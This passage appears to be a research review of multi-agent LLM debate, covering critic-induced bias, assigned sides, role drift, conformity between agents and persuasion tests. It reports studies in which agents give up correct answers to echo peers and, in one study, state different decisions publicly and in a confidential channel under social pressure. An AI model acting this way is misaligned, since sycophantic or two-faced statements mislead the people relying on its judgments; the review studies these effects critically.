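To measure bias, Ma and colleagues ran each comparison twice, the second time with a change that should not affect the verdict. They

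- swapped the order of the two answers;
- padded one answer without improving it;
- added a claim that most people prefer one of the answers; or
- told the agents to reason through the task first.

The consistency rate is the share of comparisons in which the verdict stayed the same. The tests covered nine pairings of evaluator and critic on 480 comparisons from one benchmark and 439 from another.

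Consistency fell by about 8 points on average after the critic's first contribution, and barely recovered over two more rounds. The fall was about 11 points for the instruction to reason first, 9 for order, 8 for length and 4 for majority opinion. Large models were also affected. DeepSeek-V3, with a copy of itself as critic, dropped from 82.1% to 71.5% when the order changed. The size of the fall depended heavily on the critic. On the same test, one Qwen-based evaluator lost less than 2 points with a Llama critic and almost 18 with DeepSeek-V3.

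Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but the measure does not quite show that. It counts every changed verdict, including one that moves away from the supposed majority. A critic that merely made verdicts less stable would lower consistency too. Suppose that there are two possible verdicts, that an evaluator alone gives the same one in both runs with probability $c$, and that the critic reverses each verdict with probability $q$, independently and for no good reason. The new consistency rate is

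$$c' = c\,\bigl[1 - 2q(1-q)\bigr] + (1-c)\,2q(1-q).$$

The average rate before debate was about 0.77. With $q = 0.08$, it falls to 0.69, as observed. A critic that arbitrarily overturned one verdict in twelve could therefore explain the average result without any growth in bias. To distinguish arbitrary reversals from increased bias, one would need to rerun the comparisons with a trivial change in wording, or check which way the changed verdicts moved. Either explanation counts against the critic, since arbitrary reversals are what one would expect if the evaluator could not tell the critic's objections apart.

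The experiment had no neutral second agent, so the damage might come from having any second opinion at all. Another result makes this less likely. A model that read independent judgments from two to four models, and then chose one or wrote its own, was only about 1.4 points less consistent than a single evaluator. With three or four judgments to read, there was no reliable difference. Extra agents and text therefore did little harm when no agent had to criticize another. But this setup also mixed different models and had no repeated exchange, so it is an imperfect control.

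The critic's effect depends on which model plays the role. Ma and colleagues also used a critic called PINE, a modified Qwen model whose judgments do not depend on the order of the answers. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o-mini was consistent under reordering 79.3% of the time alone, 64.8% after three rounds with a copy of itself as critic, and 83.1% after three rounds with PINE. On the second benchmark, Llama's consistency fell even with PINE, from 82.3% alone to 78.8% after three rounds, though it fell further, to 69.0%, with a copy of itself. PINE is both a different model and a less biased one, so either property could explain the difference.

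All of these figures measure whether verdicts are stable, not whether they are right, so an evaluator that always preferred the worse answer would still count as perfectly consistent.

In the 2026 study of early-token confidence, the Advocate and Skeptic collect opposite kinds of evidence about the same essay, and neither has to reject the other's verdict. Almost every essay has some strengths and some weaknesses, so both can do their job without saying anything false. But a Skeptic told to find weaknesses may list as many for a good essay as for a poor one, which leaves the marker to judge how serious they are. The study's main finding, that a model's confidence in its first tokens predicts the quality of its reasoning, could hold whether or not the opposed roles improve the marks. A test of the roles would give both agents the same balanced instructions and compare the marks with those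 of human examiners.

### Opposite verdicts to start from

The clearest gain from assigned sides comes from the debate in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), which lets agents abandon their sides. The agents decide whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the source document supports everything in it. The debate builds on the observation that models often miss errors in summaries because the text is so fluent, but can often find a real error when told that the summary is unfaithful.

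1. Four agents take part, all running on Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. The transcript opens as if two of them had already said "The summary is faithful" and the other two had said the opposite. The assignment ignores what the agents would have thought.

2. Each agent then gives a verdict with reasons, reads the others' arguments and answers again, for up to three rounds. It may drop its starting verdict at any point, which in a stricter design would count as a concession. The debate ends early if all four agree.

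3. If they still disagree at the end, several further agents read the final arguments in different orders, and a majority vote decides.

Koupaee and colleagues scored each method by balanced accuracy. If the miss rate is the share of unfaithful summaries that the method passes as faithful, and the false alarm rate is the share of faithful ones that it rejects, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{miss rate} + \text{false alarm rate}).$$

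A coin toss scores 50%. The columns below are four sets of summaries, two of meetings and interviews and two of news articles.

| Method | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 68.2 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 68.1 |
| Self-consistency | 69.1 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| Debate without starting verdicts | 69.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 70.2 |
| Debate with opposite starting verdicts | 75.1 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 75.1 |
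| Three such debates and a vote among them | 77.4 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 74.7 |

The key comparison is between the third and fourth rows, which differ only in the starting verdicts. The verdicts added 3.5 to 6.6 points on every set. Debate without them was about as good as self-consistency, so discussion among four similar copies achieved little by itself.

This control is much better than those in the other studies, but it doesn't quite equalise computation. Copies that start without assigned verdicts will often agree in the first round and stop, while agents that start on opposite sides probably debate for more rounds. Those extra rounds could explain some of the gain but are unlikely to explain all of it, since running three full debates instead of one added only 2 to 4 points on three of the sets and nothing on the fourth.

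The gain also has a price. Debate with starting verdicts missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms, and balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight however rare errors are. If a share $u$ of the summaries is unfaithful, a fall of $m$ in the miss rate and a rise of $f$ in the false alarm rate change ordinary accuracy by

$$u\,m - (1-u)\,f.$$

Only 10% of the summaries in the CNN set are unfaithful, so the share of correct verdicts would improve only if the miss rate fell by more than nine times as much as the false alarm rate rose.

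The study's second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, reflects this. It measures agreement with human labels, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect. On XSum, where about half the summaries are unfaithful, alpha was 0.37 for self-consistency and 0.50 for debate with starting verdicts. On CNN, it was 0.34 for both. This matches the accuracy formula for two debaters, in which opposition helps when there are many errors to find.

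Assigned sides helped here but hurt results badly in the competitive debates that Chen and colleagues ran on a similar task. A plausible explanation is that Chen and colleagues' debaters had to defend their assigned verdict until the end, whereas Koupaee and colleagues' agents could use theirs to look for errors and then give it up if they found none. But the two studies also used different models, numbers of agents and ways of reaching the final verdict. A direct test would be to rerun the summary debate and forbid the agents to change sides.

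When agents hold on to opposite verdicts, their disagreement can be a sign that a summary is ambiguous and has no single right verdict. In one summary, Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit", which may or may not mean that Trump commented on Brexit. Language experts marked 131 of 770 summary sentences from MeetingBank as ambiguous in ways that affect the verdict. Koupaee and colleagues tried to detect these cases automatically. They first asked one model 41 times and looked for a near-even split, which gave a balanced accuracy of 52.0%, hardly better than chance. Balanced accuracy was 66.1% when they instead looked for debates in which no agent had changed its starting verdict after three rounds.

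The arguments were even more useful. A model with a list of types of ambiguity scored 59.3%, and 71.4% when it could also read the debate. Part of that improvement may come from having more analysis to read, whether or not opponents wrote it. But the amount of analysis is a less likely explanation for the poor result from 41 separate samples. Copies of a model that answer alone tend to settle on one reading of an ambiguous sentence, and an assigned verdict gives some of them a reason to look for the other.

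## Measurements of how often agents abandon an assigned side

In the summary debate of Koupaee and colleagues, agents could drop their starting verdicts at any time. Most designs with assigned opponents need agents to keep their sides, but few researchers check whether they do. Agents abandon a side for at least two reasons. The model may judge the side to be wrong, which can happen before any other agent has spoken, or the agent may give way to the others. Only a concession to the facts can inform a judge, so a count of abandoned sides means little without data on why agents abandoned them.

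### Three advocates for political statements

Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, measured role fidelity in TRUST, a system that uses three advocates to grade political statements. The critical advocate (Gemini 2.5 Flash) looks for opposing evidence and rhetorical weaknesses. The charitable advocate (Claude Sonnet 4.6) looks for supporting evidence and good intentions. The balanced advocate (GPT-5.2) takes no position and assesses how verifiable the claims are. Each advocate scores the statement from −2 to +2 on factual quality, respect for opponents and emotional appeal, and a fixed rule converts the scores into a grade from A to E.

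The test set had 30 English and 30 German statements. A third were about economic and social policy, a third were about questions on which the research is divided, and a third were ideologically charged positions. One English example is "Rent control policies reduce housing affordability for new tenants in the long run." Gemini first fact-checked each statement five times. Mistral Large merged the results into one report, keeping any point that appeared in at least two checks. An advocate then assessed the statement five times with that report in its prompt.

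Mistral Large also classified each advocate's text as trying to legitimise the statement's position, trying to delegitimise it, or doing neither. It was instructed to judge each text by its stance and ignore particular words.

To measure drift, Dietrich puts the roles on a scale, with critical at −1, balanced at 0 and charitable at +1. The expected drift distance is the average gap between the role that the prompt assigned and the role that the classifier found:

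$$\text{drift distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|r_i^{\text{found}} - r_i^{\text{assigned}}\right|.$$

In 144 English runs with Mistral Large as the charitable advocate, the classifier read 96 texts as charitable, 33 as balanced and 15 as critical. The distance is therefore

$$\frac{96 \times 0 + 33 \times 1 + 15 \times 2}{144} \approx 0.44,$$

where 0 would mean perfect fidelity and 2 would mean that every text took the opposite side.

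Three more measures use the same counts. The directional index keeps the sign of each gap and is −0.44, but it adds no information for this role because a charitable advocate can drift only one way. The role drift index covers only the failures. It is 0.5 if they all became neutral and 1 if they all became critical, and here it is $(33 + 2 \times 15)/(2 \times 48) \approx 0.66$. The entropy of the three shares is 0 when all the texts fall in one role and 1.10 when they split evenly. Mistral's is 0.84. Entropy measures only consistency, so an advocate that always took the wrong side would get the best score, 0.

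With the system's standard prompts, the critic kept its role in 80% of 150 English runs and the balanced advocate in 89%. The charitable advocate kept its role in 10%, and the classifier labeled 69 of its texts critical and 66 balanced. Dietrich then rewrote the charitable prompt to ask for a statement's valid core or understandable intention, even when the fact-check contradicts the statement. With the new prompt, Claude kept the role in 39% of English runs and Mistral Large in 67%.

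The table gives the number of texts in each role under the new prompt for two fact-checkers, Gemini and the search service Perplexity. Dietrich prints the counts only for Mistral with Gemini's reports, but all the others can be calculated from the published drift measures.

| Charitable advocate | Language, fact-checker | Charitable | Balanced | Critical | Critical share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
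| Claude | English, Gemini | 58 | 35 | 57 | 62% |
| Claude | English, Perplexity | 67 | 41 | 42 | 51% |
| Claude | German, Gemini | 72 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| Claude | German, Perplexity | 49 | 56 | 45 | 45% |
| Mistral | English, Gemini | 96 | 33 | 15 | 31% |
| Mistral | English, Perplexity | 89 | 49 | 12 | 20% |
| Mistral | German, Gemini | 102 | 37 | 11 | 23% |
| Mistral | German, Perplexity | 103 | 31 | 16 | 34% |

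Claude turned critical more often than Mistral, but on German statements most of its failures were neutral, as most of Mistral's were everywhere. The models therefore differ in degree, whereas Dietrich describes Claude as switching to the opposing stance and Mistral as abandoning its role without reversing it.

The comparison's significance tests also treat the 150 runs in each language as independent observations, but those runs covered only 30 statements, and the five runs on a statement often agreed. If each statement counts once, the 28-point gap between the two models in English is a little over two standard errors. Claude's fall from 48% to 33% on German statements when Perplexity replaced Gemini is only a little over one standard error, though Dietrich reports it as clearly significant.

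### Whether the facts overrode the role

Dietrich attributes the drift to what he calls epistemic role override, in which a model follows its own judgment of the facts when that conflicts with its assigned role. The main evidence is how often Claude kept its role at each factual score. Under the new prompt, it kept the charitable role in every English run where it scored the statement above 0, in 51% of those where it gave a 0, and in none of the more than 70 where it gave a −1.

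In a separate test of the critical role, Gemini kept its assigned side in all 22 runs where it scored the statement −2 and in 78% of the 72 runs where the score was −1. It never kept the role in the 54 runs where it scored the statement as factually sound, and the classifier labeled all 54 of those texts as charitable.

This breakdown is weaker evidence than it appears, because the advocates assigned the scores themselves in the same runs that produced the texts. A critic that gives a statement +2 for factual quality has already stopped criticising it, so the breakdown mostly shows that an advocate's scores match its prose. They would match whether the drift was caused by the facts, the model's politics or the wording of the prompt.

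The scores clearly depend on the advocate as well as the statement. Claude gave −1 in about half of its English runs and Mistral in 22% of its runs, on the same statements and with the same fact-checker. This accounts for most of the gap between them. Suppose that Mistral had given the scores that it did, but had kept its role at each score only as often as Claude. Its fidelity would have been

$$\frac{32 \times 0 + 55 \times 0.51 + 57 \times 1}{144} \approx 59\%.$$

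About 20 of the 28 points therefore correspond to differences in the scores the two models gave, and 8 to differences in how they behaved at the same score. Mistral may judge facts more leniently, or staying charitable may have raised its scores. Having someone outside the role score the statement, ideally before any advocate reads it, would distinguish between these explanations.

The standard prompt also told every advocate that "the fact-check ALWAYS takes precedence" over its training, so an advocate that stopped being charitable after reading a damning report was arguably following its instructions. The new prompt removed that rule, though it still told the advocate to acknowledge contradictions honestly in its factual score. Dietrich concludes that better prompts can't eliminate the override. Two prompts are thin evidence for this, especially when the change from one to the other came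 with a rise from 10% to 39%. Both prompts asked for a lenient assessment, which can still be negative, whereas a debater's prompt would tell the model to defend the statement whatever it thought.

Dietrich checked the classifier by reading texts and reports no human labels, so a low percentage could mean that the advocate drifted from its assigned side or that the classifier misread the text. Dietrich also gives the same figures, 80% and 89%, as both the classifier's accuracy and the advocates' fidelity. Mistral Large classified its own texts when it played the charitable advocate, so any tendency to find them charitable would raise its score relative to Claude's.

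Dietrich's data don't support his conclusion that contradiction constrains a model more than confirmation does, which he likens to Karl Popper's view that one counterexample can refute a general claim while no number of confirmations can prove it. He compares the two roles at a factual score of −1, where the charitable advocate never kept its side and the critic kept it 78% of the time, but a negative score helps the critic. The fair comparison is between the charitable advocate on statements it scored as poor and the critic on statements it scored as sound, and there neither ever kept its role. If there is an asymmetry, it runs the other way, since Gemini's 54 failures all switched to the opposite side, while about a quarter of Claude's at −1 stopped at neutral. The two roles also ran on different models, so even that comparison is weak evidence about the roles themselves.

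Mistral sometimes kept the charitable role even in runs that it scored −1. It did so in 31% of these runs in English and 17% in German.

Conformity can't explain why advocates often abandoned their assigned sides in the single-role tests, because each worked alone, with no opponent or majority to agree with.

### The model's own leaning

Facts may not be the whole cause either. Claude kept the charitable role in 48% of English runs on economic and social policy and 50% on disputed research questions, but only 18% on ideologically charged positions. These ten positions, nearly all from the American right, include broad tariffs, tighter asylum rules, photo ID for voters and an end to diversity programmes in federal agencies. They are also the most openly normative statements in the set, so fact-checking ought to settle them the least.

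A political leaning in the model would explain this result at least as well as respect for facts would. The evidence is only suggestive, because several of the statements contain factual claims (for instance, that photo ID creates no meaningful barriers for minority voters) and the set has no matching positions from the left. Mistral did not show this pattern in English, with 66% on the charged positions compared with 54% on economic and social policy.

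An agent cast as a partisan may slide towards the model's own leaning, a tendency one might call partisan drift. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, cite *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that political bias in models influences the debates they conduct. Their own experiment shows a related effect outside politics. They had six families of models draft a constitution for a community of AI agents, with each family playing the same cast of characters. Z-AI devoted 50% of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS devoted 12%, so the shared cast evidently did not remove the differences between models.

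### An adversary that votes for everything

In the same experiment, Ricaud and Galushko tested a standing adversary by adding a "Hegemon" to half of the 40 assemblies. The Hegemon was an authoritarian antagonist with access to three texts on authoritarian constitutions. Every assembly also had a neutral secretary and five debaters with different outlooks, such as a libertarian and a pragmatist. The debaters first proposed articles separately, then reacted to the pooled proposals and made closing arguments. The secretary wrote the draft from the reactions and arguments, and everyone except the secretary then voted for or against each provision.

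The Hegemon voted against 25% of provisions overall, but the rate varied widely by model. It voted against 94% with Z-AI's model, but for every provision in every session with a small Mistral model and with Elephant Alpha, whose developer is undisclosed. The libertarian voted against 37% of provisions in Gemini's sessions, 3% in Mistral's and none in Elephant's.

In the two failed cases, Ricaud and Galushko traced the Hegemon's contributions back to its opening proposals, which it wrote without seeing anyone else's, and found them indistinguishable from cooperative ones. Social pressure therefore did not cause the failures, because the Hegemon had not opposed the group to begin with. A transcript that ends with the adversary agreeing does not show whether it gave in or never disagreed, so the useful check is to read what it writes before the debate begins.

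These percentages measure role fidelity only roughly. The Hegemon was given a persona but not told to vote no, and an authoritarian could sincerely approve of a rule that protects shared computing resources. Voting against 94% of provisions could also be as mechanical as voting for all of them. Still, an agent that never objects to any right or safeguard is hard to recognise as an authoritarian.

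The failure is also surprising given the results on political statements, where Mistral Large was the better charitable advocate. An agreeable model may be better at charitable roles than hostile ones. This is a guess, since the two Mistral models differ in size, but it suggests that a test of fidelity in one role may not predict fidelity in the opposite role.

Even among the models that opposed vigorously, adding the adversary, called the Hegemon, made no statistically detectable difference to the distribution of topics in the constitutions. The procedure made this likely, because one vote out of six can't defeat a provision under majority rule and the secretary had finished the draft before anyone voted on it. Judged by the votes, the opposition was almost purely ritual, though a comparison of topics might have missed small changes in wording.

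Speaking order seems to have mattered more. The digital rights expert, which always spoke first, supplied 36% of the clauses traceable to a debater, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to the speaking order, although the expert was also the only regular debater with a document library.

### Simulated users who correct themselves

Agents can also break role when nobody is opposing them. Developers test chatbots with models that simulate users, and a simulated user has to hold the same position as the person it simulates. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's claim, had a model write the user's next message, and compared that message with the real one.

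Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the chatbot challenged them and 8.2% after it agreed with them. The main simulator, an OpenAI model that Huang calls Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

The important factor was whether the chatbot's position was right, which Huang had another model judge. The table shows the percentage of replies that pushed back.

| Chatbot's response | Judged | Real users | Luna |
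|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user | correct | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenges the user | incorrect | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorses the user | correct | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorses the user | incorrect | 12.2 | 58.1 |

The last row is striking because when a chatbot endorses an incorrect claim, the claim is the user's own, so a simulated user that objects is disputing its own position. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, in the user's place, replied that it fails because it rests on a choice of coordinates. Another model closely read Luna's replies in 20 conversations where Luna disputed an endorsement, and found that Luna had corrected the user's own claim in ten. No real user had done so.

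The model that judged correctness came from the same family as Luna. Huang rightly treats this as a weakness, since "incorrect" may mean only that the model family disagrees. It is almost an advantage for studying assigned sides, where the question is whether an agent drops a position that conflicts with its model's prior belief. However, the comparison was exploratory, and the prompt told Luna to continue as the user without stating a position to defend.

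A second OpenAI model and two larger Claude models did better in one respect, varying their objections with the chatbot's stance about as much as real users did. However, they still objected more when the chatbot was wrong, and more often overall. Showing Luna examples of real replies did not help. In a smaller test, telling it to rely only on what the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed lowered its rate of objection to endorsements of incorrect claims from 56.6% to 41.3%.

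Abandoning an assigned side is a defect in a simulation of people, but it can give a judge useful information. Luna disputed its assigned position 3.6 times as often when the position was judged incorrect as when it was judged correct, so such a dispute should raise a judge's estimate that the position is wrong. The judge can make this inference only if it knows which side the agent was assigned. A system that pools the advocates' scores, as TRUST does, discards that information and makes the advocates appear to agree independently.

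### Giving way to other agents

None of the failures described so far required an opponent. Most research on agents giving up their positions in debate covers agents that choose their own answers and aren't instructed to keep them. This research is only indirect evidence about assigned sides, because an agent told to disagree no matter what has a reason to keep its position that these agents lack.

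Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied sycophancy between debaters, which they define as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's task in the debate. They had pairs and trios of Qwen and Llama models debate multiple-choice questions for five rounds, with a judge in some debates. The version with a judge borrows from the two-sided system of Liang and colleagues, but neither version's prompts assign sides to the debaters.

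Their disagreement collapse rate covers questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. It is the share of these questions that did not end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. Without a judge, the rate ranged from 55% to 86% for pairs and from 27% to 52% for trios. With a judge, a collapse means that the judge picked a wrong answer, and the rate ranged from 31% to 59%.

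Without a judge, the collapse rate includes debates that ended in continued disagreement, although its name suggests only agents giving in. A pair counts as a collapse even if one agent correctly held its position for five rounds, so the high rates for pairs can't be read as rates of sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues have two measures that come closer. The negative agreement rate is the share of disagreements in which at least one agent had the right answer but none still held it one round later. The sycophancy score is GPT-5-mini's rating, from 0 to 100, of how far an agent echoes the others without reasoning of its own. The two measures correlated at 0.90 across the settings of a commonsense test, which Yao and colleagues interpret as a sign that agents lose right answers by echoing. However, part of the correlation comes from how the sycophancy score is defined. The rating instructions tell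 GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match the others, so an agent that never changes its answer can hardly score high.

Yao and colleagues also used prompts to vary how agreeable the agents were, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that values harmony above accuracy. The effect was small. Across 45 combinations of personas, pairs of Qwen models scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on the commonsense questions, compared with 83.6% for pairs without personas and 85.5% for one Qwen model working alone. Pairs of peacemakers did worst. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two personas, though pairs of troublemakers did best when Qwen debated Llama on the same questions. A troublemaker may disagree when it sees a reason to, so this experiment doesn't test an assigned stance either.

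*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the change in agents' answers during a debate comes from the other agents, using a control that the earlier work lacked. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 questions. The analysis kept the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy answered these again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer: it reconsidered alone, saw the others' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning.

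In 37% of the 5,200 cases, a copy changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 (29%) of the remaining 3,277 cases, the copy switched to another agent's answer after seeing the answers without any reasons, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. In another 487, the copy switched only after also seeing the reasoning, which is the closest the experiment comes to persuasion.

Both effects corrected some answers and spoiled others. Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 spoiled a right one and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another. The 487 cases that followed the reasoning turned out no better, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors. A majority vote after the full exchange was right on 77.35% of questions, the same as a vote after the copies had reconsidered alone, but the exchange used 57% more tokens.

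The size of the effects depends on the model and the wording. With no peers present, models changed between 12% (a DeepSeek model) and 74% (a Qwen model) of their answers. In a separate test on science questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when explicitly asked to reconsider, compared with 8.8% when just asked to answer again. Studies of assigned sides need the same control. Before attributing a concession to an opponent's influence, they should check whether the agent also concedes when asked to restate its case with no opponent present.

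Smaller models seem more likely to conform. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten identical agents with no assigned roles, using models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In the worst case, the agents adopted the majority answer 85.5% of the time. Conformity was already high when each agent saw only two others. Debate was never more accurate than letting the agents correct themselves alone, and it used two to three times as many tokens.

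### What agents say in public

An agent that gives way may say one thing to the group and another elsewhere. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models and pairs of agents in unequal positions, such as a senior academic and a junior researcher deciding whether to submit a manuscript early. The study falls between assigned and free debate because the prompts gave each agent a role with reasons to prefer one decision but did not dictate a stance or tell the agents to agree or persuade.

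At every turn, each agent produced a public statement, which entered the debate, and an off-the-record one, which the prompt described as confidential. Without added pressure, the more dependent agent's two statements recommended different decisions about 3% of the time. This rose to around 40% when the researchers added a past favour or a future benefit that discouraged disagreement. The agent often moved towards its partner's position in public, and in some confidential statements it gave career risk or a debt to a sponsor as the reason. Background that reinforced each agent's own role had hardly any effect.

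Models differed as widely as they did in the constitution drafting. Under pressure from a past relationship, the public and confidential decisions diverged 92% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues caution that the confidential channel doesn't reveal what a model believes. The confidential answer is also an output shaped by a prompt, and a model may have learned from fiction and office memoirs that people speak more frankly off the record. Still, the divergence shows that an agent's public concession can be a poor guide to what it would have recommended a moment earlier in a different setting.

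The same gap can exist inside the model. In *Silent Dissent*, agents that gave in to their peers still often encoded the fact behind their first answer. These agents had no assigned sides, and their peers were scripted. For example, an agent might complete a sentence about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands with "Madrid", then switch to "Rome" after three peers say Rome. Nobody mentions Spain, so the fact to look for in the agent's activations after the switch is Spain.

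Agents running on a small Qwen model gave in to three peers 8% of the time, compared with 25% for Gemma, 39% for a larger Qwen model and 90% for Llama. To detect the unspoken fact, the researchers translated the activations of certain inner layers into a ranking of words. They measured how often the fact was among the top 100 and subtracted the rate for an unrelated place. Among agents that gave in, the difference was 0.85 for the small Qwen model, 0.22 for the larger one and 0.24 for Gemma, but only 0.03 for Llama.

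How often the agents gave in depended heavily on whether they could see their own earlier answer. When the researchers hid it, the small Qwen model's rate rose from 8% to 89%, while Llama's fell somewhat, to 71%. A debate system that drops old turns to shorten its transcript could therefore unintentionally change how often its agents give in.

Agents that had given in could sometimes still use the retained fact. In an exploratory test, the researchers strengthened the activation pattern for the original fact in these agents. The small Qwen model then returned to its first answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened the pattern for an unrelated place. The same intervention had no effect on Llama and almost none on Gemma, so a fact can be detectable without still influencing the answer.

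In the control condition closest to an assigned stance, a coordinator told every agent to state a particular wrong answer regardless of what it believed, and the agents almost always complied. The original fact then nearly vanished from their activations, with the measure of its presence falling from 0.73 to 0.25 in the small Qwen model and to 0.04 or less in the other three. *Silent Dissent* offers the plausible explanation that an agent told what to say doesn't need to work out its own answer. If so, a debater that argues its assigned side as told may have no suppressed opinion to detect.

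## Persuasion tests of agents arguing against their own beliefs

An agent that sticks to its assigned side may still argue it badly, as people assigned to dissent sometimes do. Researchers can test for this by comparing how well a model argues for the answer it would give anyway with how well it argues for the opposite answer. But judges have leanings too, so an advocate can argue well and still lose because the judge disagrees with its side.

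### Debates on questions with measured beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They collected 300 questions without an official right answer. Most were about moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Another 50 were about contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

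Four models answered each question five times: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt did not allow neutral answers, and the most frequent answer counted as the model's prior belief. Carro and colleagues then reworded the questions and dropped any on which even one model became inconsistent, leaving 145 questions.

The same models then debated these questions in pairs, with each model taking three turns of about 200 words. Their prompts made winning the primary objective and included the instruction "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your stance." Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, read each debate and had to choose one of the two stances.

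In the simultaneous format, neither debater saw the other's current turn before writing its own. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read each debate in both orders, for 24 verdicts per question. In the sequential format, the first speaker chose its side after reading a description of the judge, and the second speaker saw the first speaker's argument before replying.

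Carro and colleagues rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A debater with rating $E_1$ should beat one with rating $E_2$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

In simultaneous debates, o3 scored 111, Claude 13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini −88. Based on the gap between their scores, o3 would be expected to win 76% of its debates against Gemini, and it won 80%.

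They then split each model into two players, one that argued for its prior beliefs and one that argued against them. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their beliefs. In sequential debates, the gap was fairly small for both o3, the best debater, and Gemini, one of the two weakest, so its size did not simply depend on a model's overall strength. Claude was rated almost as high as o3 when both argued for their own beliefs, but much lower when both argued against them.

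In consultancy, where a single model argues for one side and answers the judge's questions, models also won more often when their stance matched their beliefs, whether or not they had chosen the stance.

### The judge's own beliefs

Do agents argue worse for a side they reject, or does the judge reject the same side? The judge's verdicts hardly depended on who was debating. For a given question, it chose its more frequent stance in 84.5% of simultaneous debates, 85.9% of sequential ones and 77.7% of consultancies. Some of this agreement is automatic, because even a coin rarely splits exactly evenly. Over an even number $n$ of tosses, the more frequent side has an expected share of

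$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2},$$

which is 58% for 24 verdicts, 61% for 12 and 64% for 8. The judge was still far more consistent than that.

In the simultaneous format, each pair of models exchanged sides, so if the better debater always won, each stance would have won half the time. Something about the stances themselves mattered more. Carro and colleagues suspect the judge's own beliefs. Suppose that the judge picks its favoured stance 84.5% of the time regardless of the arguments, and that the debaters share its preference on 90% of questions (an invented figure). A debater arguing for its belief then wins with probability

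$$0.9 \times 0.845 + 0.1 \times 0.155 \approx 78\%,$$

even if it argues both sides equally well.

The test includes only questions that all four models answered consistently, which favours questions with obvious answers and makes the models likely to share beliefs. One question is whether a judge should accept a large bribe, and another is whether to mock a stranger's height to amuse friends. Arguing against its beliefs in the first case would require a model to defend bribery, and a capable human advocate would probably lose that debate too.

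The judge's consistency does not rule out weak advocacy, because the believed stance would also win consistently if all four models believed the same thing and argued it better. When every debater shares a belief, running more debates cannot separate the effect of believing a stance from the appeal of the stance.

The way out is to use questions on which models disagree. Suppose that model A consistently favours stance X and model B consistently favours Y. Two copies of A debate the question, one on each side, and then two copies of B do the same before the same judge. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the shares of debates that X wins in the two cases, the effect of belief is

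$$w_A - w_B.$$

The judge's preference for X raises both shares, so it largely cancels in the difference. General debating skill also cancels, because each debater faces a copy of itself. A positive difference would mean models argue better for what they believe. The judge should come from a different model family from A and B, so it doesn't favour one model's style.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the idea that the judge's views decide these debates. The researchers assembled around 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models answered the questions alone, with the option of calling a question debatable. In debates, two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie.

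After debates, the models were less neutral on controversial questions, matters of taste, moral dilemmas, disputed causes and unsolved problems. Replacing the debaters with larger or smaller models hardly changed how often a judge declared a tie. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. This result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a judge could declare ties just as often and still pick different winners.

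They also had models write a short case for each stance and score each case separately from 0 to 10. Judges often gave equal scores when both cases were well argued, but usually picked a side when they compared the two directly. The models could evidently argue either side competently, but a ten-point scale might miss small differences.

### Better arguments for the losing side

In a second test by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments without being told which was which. In each pair, the same model had argued for and against its prior belief on a question. GPT-5-chat more often judged the argument against the model's belief to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. But it judged that argument to be less aggressive only 46% of the time, so models were slightly more aggressive when they argued against their beliefs.

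This counts against the idea that models argue weakly for positions they don't believe. Carro and colleagues suggest a comparison with human lying, which takes effort and can produce longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far it applies to models. A simpler explanation is that an unpopular stance needs more defending than a widely accepted one, such as that judges should refuse bribes.

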